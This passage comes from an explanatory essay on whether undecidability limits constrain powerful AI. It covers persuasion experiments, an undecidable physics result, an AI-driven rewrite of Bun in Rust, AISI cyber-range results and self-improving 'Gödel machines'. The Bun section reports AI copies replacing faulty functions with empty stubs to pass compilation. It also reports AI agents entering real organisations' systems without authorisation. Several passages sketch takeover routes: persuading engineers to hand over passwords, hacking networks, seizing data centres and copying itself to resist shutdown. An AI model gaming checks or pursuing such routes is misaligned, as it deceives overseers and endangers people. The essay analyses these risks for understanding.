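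For people worried about powerful AI, this is more encouraging than anything in Gödel's theorem. A machine can be far better than people on average and still have a flaw that a much weaker player can exploit repeatedly. People with a copy of an AI system could search it for such flaws in advance, but they can't count on finding one in time. The attackers practised in a huge number of games where losing had no consequences, while a takeover attempt might have to be stopped at the first try. An AI system with access to a rival's software could run the same kind of search.

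### Negotiation and forecasting

Most conflicts also involve other people's intentions, which a player cannot see on a board. The board game Diplomacy is closer to such conflicts. Seven players compete for control of Europe, make private agreements, and then move at the same time, so anybody can break a promise. Players can also reward and punish one another, which makes best replies uncomputable in some repeated games.

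In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy against people, negotiating with them in ordinary English. Meta's researchers reported in *Science* that it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Neither Cicero nor the people it beat had a perfect reply to every possible opponent.

Entrants in forecasting tournaments estimate the probabilities of real events, such as election results and ceasefires. In the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in a contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, and in 2026 an AI system won a forecasting tournament. Good forecasts help anyone who has to choose between plans. But tournament forecasts don't usually affect the events they predict, whereas an enemy who learns of a forecast may change his plans.

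These results show that machines can compete with people when information is incomplete and proof is impossible. They are weaker evidence about war. A Diplomacy player knows all the legal moves, and a forecaster gets a clearly worded question and eventually learns the answer. In a war, however, an enemy may do something that nobody had thought of as a move, and there are too few wars to practise on. KataGo's trouble with rings suggests that a machine could fail badly in a situation unlike those it learned from. Human commanders have often failed in the same way, by preparing for the previous war.

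## Do the theorems protect people from being predicted or persuaded?

Someone who learns of a prediction about himself can try to make it wrong. Turing's halting proof uses the same trick, with a program that does the opposite of what a supposed halting checker predicts. If people can do this to a machine's predictions, they might seem safe from a machine that tries to outguess them, and perhaps from one that tries to persuade them.

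### Doing the opposite

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gave an exact version of this argument. In the simplest case, a machine tells Anna that she will turn her head left, and she turns it right. If it had said "right", she would have turned left. However much information it has about her, it can't tell her correctly which way she will turn.

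The obvious remedy is to keep the prediction secret. Scriven argued that this doesn't always work, because Anna may be able to work out the prediction for herself. His proof makes three assumptions about her:

1. She chooses rationally among two or more options and is able to take any of them.
2. Surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference between her best and worst options.
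3. She knows what information the predictor has, and she can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

Suppose the predictor's information implied that Anna would take a certain option. She would work this out and take a different one, making the implication false. The information must therefore contain a mistake or imply nothing definite about her choice. Giving the predictor more information doesn't make her choice predictable, because by the third assumption Anna knows that information too. Scriven compared this to Gödel's theorem, in which some sentence remains unprovable in a formal system however much one strengthens it.

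The second assumption rarely holds in ordinary life. Somebody offered a job at double her salary won't turn it down just because a machine predicted she would accept. The third would require Anna to know everything the machine knows about her. Scriven accepted that a predictor with secret data can succeed, but he advised saving the data until the predictor can gain a great deal by using them, because acting on a good prediction tends to reveal the data behind it.

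The argument works just as well for machines as for people. Scriven noted that it is easy to program a computer to defy predictions.

A habit of defiance can even make a person easier to control. If the machine's operator knows that Anna defies its announcements and wants her to turn right, he can have it announce "left". He then knows what she will do, and she can avoid this only by working out what he privately expects.

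### Who finishes calculating first?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and his co-author Jane Richardson pointed out that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that the predictor and Anna can both have enough time and computing power to finish their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if he had enough to finish his, and Anna must have enough to finish hers as well. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other does, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could finish.

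A simplified case shows why it might be false. Suppose the predictor has to work through every step Anna will take before she chooses, and then needs at least one more step to read off the result. Anna has to do the same with his calculation. Each can finish only if they can do more steps than the other, so they can't both finish.

Suppose Anna must leave a building at noon by the north gate or the south gate, and a debt collector wants to be waiting at the gate she will use. At eleven, he and Anna have the same data about her.

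- If he tells her which gate he expects her to use, she takes the other.
- If he keeps quiet and his computer needs ten minutes, while hers would need five hours to copy the calculation, she has no result by noon. She falls back on her ordinary reasons, such as the south gate being nearer her bus stop. His computer can allow for this, so he is waiting there.
- If her computer is much the faster, his can't work through everything hers will do by noon. He has to guess.

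When the prediction is secret, the side with more computing power wins, so anyone trying to hide from a powerful machine is at a disadvantage.

Lewis and Richardson accepted a weaker conclusion, that for any predictor there could be somebody who escapes it. It doesn't follow that one person could escape every predictor. The Gödel-based reassurance relies on a similar unsupported inference, from each machine to all machines at once. Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider who may calculate for as long as she likes before choosing. But the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and each might go on calculating forever.

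Philosophers still discuss the paradox, mostly because of what it might imply about free will. Takács uses it to argue against scientific determinism, reasoning that no physical agent can predict itself. Syrakos (2024) replies in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that the paradox shows only that one can't make a prediction while also acting to disprove it. Neither conclusion rules out someone else secretly making a correct prediction.

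### Tossing a coin

Tossing a coin is a better defence for Anna than calculation. The debt collector will then be at the right gate half the time, however fast his computer is. The same defence works in Matching Pennies.

The predictor does worse when there are more options. Scriven gave an example from the Cold War in which a defender can properly protect only one city and has a 75% chance of stopping an attack on it. If the attacker picks at random between two cities, the defender's chance of stopping the attack is half of 75%, or 37.5%. With five possible targets, it falls to 15%.

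This defence requires only a coin toss that the opponent can't predict, not a theorem about computation. It protects people in contests where the opponent gains by guessing their choice, such as hiding, bluffing and choosing a patrol route. But it is useless if the debt collector can watch both gates, and a chess player who picked moves at random would lose quickly.

Random choice is also a poor defence against persuasion, because a voter who decided by tossing a coin would be immune to good arguments as well as propaganda.

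### Predicting a crowd

A machine can persuade people without being certain about any one of them. Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 100,000 undecided voters and raises each one's chance of voting for its candidate from 50% to 53%. The candidate can expect about 3,000 extra votes, even though nobody knows which voters the chatbot swayed.

Predictions about groups can remain correct even after they are published. Scriven discusses a result by the economist Herbert Simon, who showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact and correct forecast by allowing for the forecast's effect on voters. Suppose that 62% of voters would support a candidate if no poll appeared, but he loses half a point for every point above 50 that a published poll gives him. A poll giving him 62% would reduce his vote to 56%. If the pollster publishes 58% instead, he loses four points and gets 58%.

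Scriven objected that a pollster may be unable to publish a correct forecast when voters react abruptly. Suppose that 55% of voters support a candidate, but 15% of all voters desert him if a poll shows him ahead. Publishing any figure above 50% reduces his vote to 40%, while any other figure leaves it at 55%, so no published forecast can be right. Scriven is correct about this case, but the pollster still knows how each announcement would change the vote, which is more useful than a correct forecast to somebody who wants to change the result.

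### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Researchers have measured how far AI systems shift average opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a language model for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

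A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by nearly 12 points more than the control. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

The researchers gave some models participants' initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and trained others on details such as age and party. This information increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average, and never by more than one point. If persuasion depended on predicting individuals accurately, the information should have helped much more.

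Rough predictions helped more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how much a reply would change somebody's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely available models, and made a small one of these at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the leading commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points. The estimates didn't have to be right about everybody, as long as they led to better replies on average.

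The most effective instruction, to give people facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But only 62% of the March GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling one model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

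Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Against debaters and canvassers

These results don't show whether AI persuades better than a skilled person does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions, with a typical conversation lasting 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

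The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers chose the best lay persuaders through a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
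|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual's estimated effect was above the AI average in the main analysis of the first two experiments.

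The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and responded in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. This suggests that their advantage came from the amount of information they gave, not from special insight into people's minds.

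Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). A persuader who can quickly produce plausible claims therefore has an advantage even if many of those claims are wrong.

### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

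Earlier the same year, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, reported two experiments with 14,779 British adults. They asked participants to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty, with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI systems raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

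The methods that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still added 16.2 points. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Getting supporters to act can decide an election or produce a large protest, but it is different from changing an opponent's mind, and results about opinions don't reliably predict whether supporters will act.

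### Results that point the other way

AI looks less persuasive in older studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. The models' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But results varied greatly between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single written messages instead of conversations, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Even if models and people are equally persuasive, that is not very reassuring, because a company can run many copies of a model at once.

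People's suspicions can affect how persuasive they find a model. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), participants who received a strong warning about a model's political bias rated it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive. They were also less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, suggests that chatbots may make people with extreme views more entrenched. Its evidence on this point comes only from reading the conversations, so further research would need to test it.

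However, people can still be persuaded when they know that someone is trying to persuade them. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments by Lin and colleagues, describes how chatbots influenced Americans' preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but on average they didn't do the opposite out of spite.

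### How long the effects last and how far they reach

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments on what makes AI persuasive, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The researchers who tested the debaters and canvassers contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity conversations were offered another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, their donations showed no remaining effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

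A short-lived effect can still matter if the conversation takes place the day before a vote, or if people talk to the same system every day. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

The participants, who were paid and had agreed to talk with a stranger, were also unusually attentive. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get people to listen. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) concluded that traditional campaigning was much easier to scale up, and that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) is also sceptical, arguing that most people will keep seeing little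 political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a chatbot could talk a whole country into something. The objection is weaker when people start the conversation themselves, as hundreds of millions now do every week. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a language model shifted opinions even when the model had no instruction to persuade.

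The largest gap in the evidence is that the experiments did not test high-stakes actions. The actions they tested required only a signature or part of a pound, so the results don't show whether an AI system could persuade an official to start a war or an engineer to hand over a data centre's passwords. People in such jobs have training, colleagues to consult and much more to lose. They may also trust someone they know more than any stranger, and none of the participants in the experiments knew their persuader.

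A persuader could succeed without correctly predicting how any particular person would respond. Suppose an AI system has only a 2% chance of persuading any one engineer to hand over a password, but can approach 100 of them separately. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In practice the chance could be much lower, because most of the engineers would refuse and a single report to the security team might end the attempt.

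## Do unprovable truths get in the way of engineering or of taking resources?

Strategists and persuaders deal with people, who may learn of a prediction and act to make it false. Engineers deal mostly with materials and machines, which don't react to predictions. But limits like incompleteness apply to physics too. Whether a material has a certain basic property can depend on whether a program ever halts, so no general method can predict it. This would be a serious obstacle if engineers had to make such predictions before they could build anything.

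### A material that encodes the halting problem

Near absolute zero, a material settles into its ground state, the state of lowest energy. The spectral gap is the difference in energy between the ground state and the next state up. A disturbance must carry at least as much energy as the gap to lift the material out of its ground state, so even the slightest disturbance can do this when there is no gap. Much of a material's behaviour at low temperatures depends on whether it has a gap.

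Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. They studied idealised materials in which particles sit on a square grid and interact only with their nearest neighbours, by the same rule everywhere, given as a finite table of numbers. A material is gapped if it has a single ground state, or state of lowest energy, and the gap stays above some fixed size however large the grid becomes. It is gapless if, as the grid grows without limit, other states have energies as close as you like to that of the ground state.

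For every whole number n, Cubitt and his co-authors constructed a rule that makes the material gapped if a certain Turing machine halts on the input n, and gapless if it doesn't.

1. One part of the rule gives the lowest energy to a pattern of squares of many sizes, which continues across the grid without ever repeating exactly.
2. Another part makes the particles along one edge of each square hold a record of the Turing machine's run on n, which the rule contains in coded form. The record is a single quantum state that combines all the steps, so nothing has to move. Larger squares have room for longer runs.
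3. A record in which the machine halts costs a little extra energy. If the machine halts on n, every large enough square adds this cost, and the total grows without limit as the grid grows. If the machine never halts, no square adds it.
4. The particles can also all be "off", with no record and zero energy. If the machine halts, the off state ends up alone at the bottom, at least one unit of energy below everything else, and the material is gapped. If the machine never halts, the states with records stay at the bottom. The rule spaces their energies so closely that there is no gap.

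A program that could always tell gapped materials from gapless ones would therefore solve the halting problem. Cubitt and colleagues also showed that for any consistent formal system for mathematics, there are particular materials that the system can't prove to be either gapped or gapless. So there are unprovable truths about matter, or at least about idealised matter.

### Measuring a finite sample

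Any grid that people can build is finite, and a program with enough time could calculate its gap to any accuracy. The calculation might take impractically long, because describing even a 10-by-10 grid of particles with two states each can take 2 to the power of 100 numbers, or roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. Researchers can instead cool a sample and measure how much energy it takes to disturb it.

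But a measurement on a small sample may not carry over to a larger one. In some of these materials, a small grid looks gapless because none of its squares has room for a run that halts. Above a certain size, a full-sized gap appears. No program can calculate that size for every n. Physicists often simulate small systems and extrapolate to large ones, and Cubitt and colleagues point out that any such method must fail for some materials.

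That is a fair warning to an engineer who tests a one-centimetre component and then builds a one-metre version, but she can address it by testing the one-metre version too. An engineer who needs only the small component can ignore how a larger one would behave.

She is also unlikely to meet such a material. Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial" and say they do not know whether the result survives small changes in the rule. Their particles may need an enormous number of possible states. Later work has extended the result to other idealised materials, including chains of particles, which the 2015 paper had left open (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension*, 2018), and models with an additional symmetry (*Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians*, 2024). But the undecidable behaviour is unstable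 in chains, according to *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026).

Physicists are used to working without proofs of this kind. In 1983, Duncan Haldane conjectured that certain chains of magnetic particles have a gap. Nobody had proved it by 2015, but numerical evidence strongly supported it, and physicists kept studying magnets without a proof. A machine with access to a laboratory can take the same measurements as people, so people have no advantage here.

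### Tests, margins and simple designs

Suppose an engineer needs a cable that can lift two tonnes. She pulls 50 sample cables until they break, and the weakest breaks at nine tonnes. She approves the design for two, because even a cable a quarter as strong as the weakest sample would hold. She doesn't need to predict exactly when a particular cable will snap, which would require knowing about every tiny crack in the steel.

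Like the delivery firm's ten-minute limit, the safety margin lets her avoid the hard question. Even a wide margin may be too small if she tested only new cables, because those tests don't measure the effect of ten years of corrosion. Gödel's theorems don't cause that problem, and the usual remedy is to test old cables too.

Software has less room for safety margins, because one wrong character can break a program. Programmers rely more on tests and on writing only programs they can analyse. Many crashes happen because a program uses memory after releasing it for other uses. No checker can correctly tell for every program whether it will do this, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem.

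The programming language Rust gets around this with strict rules about which part of a program controls each piece of memory. Its compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions for the computer, rejects any ordinary Rust program that breaks the rules. It also rejects some programs that would run safely, much as a termination prover fails on some loops that do end. Programmers put up with this because they can usually rewrite the program in a form the compiler accepts. Where they can't, they mark the code "unsafe" and check it themselves.

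An AI system can run tests, leave margins and write in a language that rules out common mistakes, just as an engineer can.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI systems can already get far in this way on a large job, as the translation of Bun into the programming language Rust shows. Bun is a toolkit for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner originally wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used AI to translate the whole program.

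Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it by hand. Copies of Anthropic's Claude translated it in 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 working at once. At Anthropic's list prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. In the main run, one copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, two others reviewed it and another corrected it. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. The compiler later found about 16,000 errors, which the copies used as a list of things to fix.

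They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner adopted the new version only after every test passed on all six kinds of computer Bun supports. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to achieve this.

Sumner did have to supervise the work. About two minutes into the main run, some copies began using commands that interfered with other copies' work, so he banned those commands. Later, some copies got code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, and added long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem went away within hours. For most of the 11 days he read the output and adjusted the instructions, but he did not correct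 the code by hand.

Nobody proved that the new Bun behaves like the old one. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide this for every pair of programs. The tests caught most of the differences, but 19 known faults got through, mostly where similar-looking code means different things in the two languages. In one case, the code performed a necessary step inside a type of check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the step disappeared too. The team has since fixed all 19 faults, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

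Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral witness. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed part of his account. He looked inside the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his own computer and found an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust files. He concluded that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices. Sumner is still the only source for the cost and the amount of supervision.

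A translation is also easier to check than a new design, because the old program and its tests already define what the new one should do. Someone designing a new drug or engine has no such reference and has to wait for physical experiments. The Bun project shows that AI systems can do a lot of engineering without proofs, but it is weaker evidence about factories and weapons.

### One flaw against all flaws

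Work like this is one way to gain resources, since companies will pay for it, although the money goes to whoever runs the AI system. Another way is to break into the computers that control money, data or other computers.

The limits on checking programs hinder defenders more than attackers. By Rice's theorem, no program can examine all software and correctly report every flaw in how it behaves. A firm can be certain that its software is safe only if it knows that no flaw remains. An intruder needs only one flaw and can test it by trying it, so the limit on proof doesn't protect anyone from attack.

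Many intruders don't need a new flaw. In an annual report covering the year to August 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Two were attacks on software or services that outsiders could reach. The others were phishing, in which someone sends a deceptive message to get a password or other access, and the misuse of valid accounts. Even a perfect program checker would not stop a thief from logging in with a stolen password.

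Defenders don't have to remove every flaw, though. They can divide a network so that one flaw doesn't open all of it, keep backups to recover from an attack, and watch for intruders. If an attack takes 32 steps and the defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each one, the probability that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The attacker then has the harder job, provided that somebody is watching and can respond in time.

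### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of computation that AISI allowed.

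A success rate of three in ten sounds unreliable, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all five of five attempts fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

The attempts may not be independent. Suppose a model can always break into three of ten networks and never into the other seven. Trying the same network five times is then no better than trying once, although an attacker who doesn't mind which network he gets into can try five different ones. On a real network, a failed attempt could also alert the defenders, who might close the route that later attempts would use.

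Ten attempts are also too few to measure the success rate well. By the usual statistical standard, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The chance of at least one success in five attempts would then be from about 30% to more than 99%.

Models soon got better results. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial control systems. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder network.

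| Simulated network | Model | Reported in 2026 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
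| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

"Zero Energy" represents a company that does commercially sensitive research. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for attackers. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes. The builders had spent five months on it, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer, according to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026).

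The attacks were also cheap, with a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models learned about the network the way a researcher learns about an unfamiliar system. According to AISI's technical report, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

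### How realistic were the tests?

AISI's first two networks were small and poorly defended, and the models started with access to them. No defenders responded, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Zero Energy was more realistic, but the conditions still favoured the attackers. Help Net Security reports that automated protection was running but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attacks. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and used no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual for a company today. AISI had also disabled the models' usual safeguards.

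A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The result is better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

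Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

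He also expects comparable abilities to appear during 2027 in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company's safeguards on its own service would not restrict people who used those models. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, as the Bun team already does. This may protect people well from criminals who use AI, but it would protect them less well from AI systems that were trying to take control, if the defenders depended on those same systems.

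### Getting in and keeping control

Such intrusions are not confined to simulations. AI agents entered real organisations' systems without authorisation in 2026, as their developers disclosed.

People are also using AI in attacks. In December, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, revealed that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The term leaves unclear how much of the work AI did, and the article does not claim that an AI system acted on its own. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though some of the increase may be because victims have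 become better at recognising and reporting them.

An AI system that takes money or computers by hacking may also fail to keep them. Suppose it transfers £5 million to its own accounts. Once the owner notices, the banks may freeze the accounts or reverse the transfers. If the system takes over the computers in a data centre, the staff can disconnect them, the police can remove them, and the electricity company can cut off the power. The system might get round some of this by spending the money quickly, copying itself to other computers or paying people to help. Criminal gangs do keep stolen money for years.

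None of these obstacles comes from Gödel's or Turing's theorem, and there is little evidence about how well an AI system would deal with them. AISI's simulations end when the model gains control of the network, so they do not test whether it could keep that control, let alone hold a power station or a port, against thousands of people working together to take it back.

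## Who is held back when a program cannot be fully checked?

An AI system that had taken over a data centre could use the computers to build a better version of itself. Before switching over, it would have to judge whether the new version was better and would pursue the same aims. People face much the same decision whenever a company wants to release a new AI system. By Rice's theorem, no method can make such judgments correctly for every program. The limits have practical effects here, but how large these effects are depends on how much certainty each side demands.

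### A machine that waits for a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving program that insists on complete certainty. It works as follows.

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside it.
2. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting program, what is known about the environment, and a goal, such as the total reward the machine can expect over its lifetime.
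3. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a new program and a proof. It is looking for a proof that switching to the new program now would achieve more of the goal than keeping the old one.
4. As soon as it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

If kept, the old program would continue searching for something better, so a proof in favour of switching also shows that it isn't worth waiting for a better rewrite. The proof can allow for an unpredictable world, because the axioms can include probabilities and the goal can be an expected value.

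Because of Gödel's theorem, such a machine has to ignore some real improvements. Its axioms may be too weak to prove that a change is useful, or the proof may take too long to find. This did not worry Schmidhuber, who argued that people can't do much without a proof either. But engineers constantly adopt changes that nobody has proved useful, because they tried them and they worked. With suitable axioms, a Gödel machine might prove that testing a change and keeping it if it does well is worthwhile. Somebody would have to supply those axioms, though, and nobody has built a practical Gödel machine that works by proof.

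### Trusting a successor

The most straightforward way for a machine to approve a successor by proof runs into another difficulty. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called it the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They studied machines that approve the construction of very similar machines, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

The obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a formal system F with enough arithmetic and any sentence S. If F proves "if F has a proof of S, then S is true", then F proves S. In other words, F can vouch for its own proofs of S only if it already has one. This follows from Gödel's second theorem:

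1. Suppose F proves "if F has a proof of S, then S".
2. Add the negation of S to F as an axiom, and call the new system F*. Since F* proves that S is false, it also proves that F has no proof of S.
3. If F has no proof of S, adding the negation of S cannot cause a contradiction. F* can prove this too, so F* proves its own consistency.
4. By the second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So F* is inconsistent, which means that F proves S.

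Suppose a machine acts only when F proves that the action is safe, and it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. To justify building it, the machine has to argue inside F that the successor will be safe because it will do only what F proves to be safe. Löb's theorem blocks the step from "F proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe", except for actions that F can already prove safe. The machine would therefore have to check the successor's actions one by one in advance, which would leave little reason to build it.

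The machine can often approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because F can prove that the weaker system is reliable. That successor could then approve only a still weaker one, so the machines' reasoning would weaken with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this problem but considered it only partly solved.

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, infers from Löb's theorem that people can verify the safety of human-level AI only with some probability. This claim is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem limits what a system can prove about its own reliability, but it doesn't prevent somebody with stronger axioms from proving that the system is reliable, or from proving a particular fact about a particular program.

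The obstacle also disappears if the machine doesn't demand a proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that it does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would pass their properties on to their successors. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. Such an agent can approve a successor that is probably reliable, but it must accept some risk of being wrong.

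### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with tests. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. An extra tool, for example, might improve one language model's performance and worsen another's.

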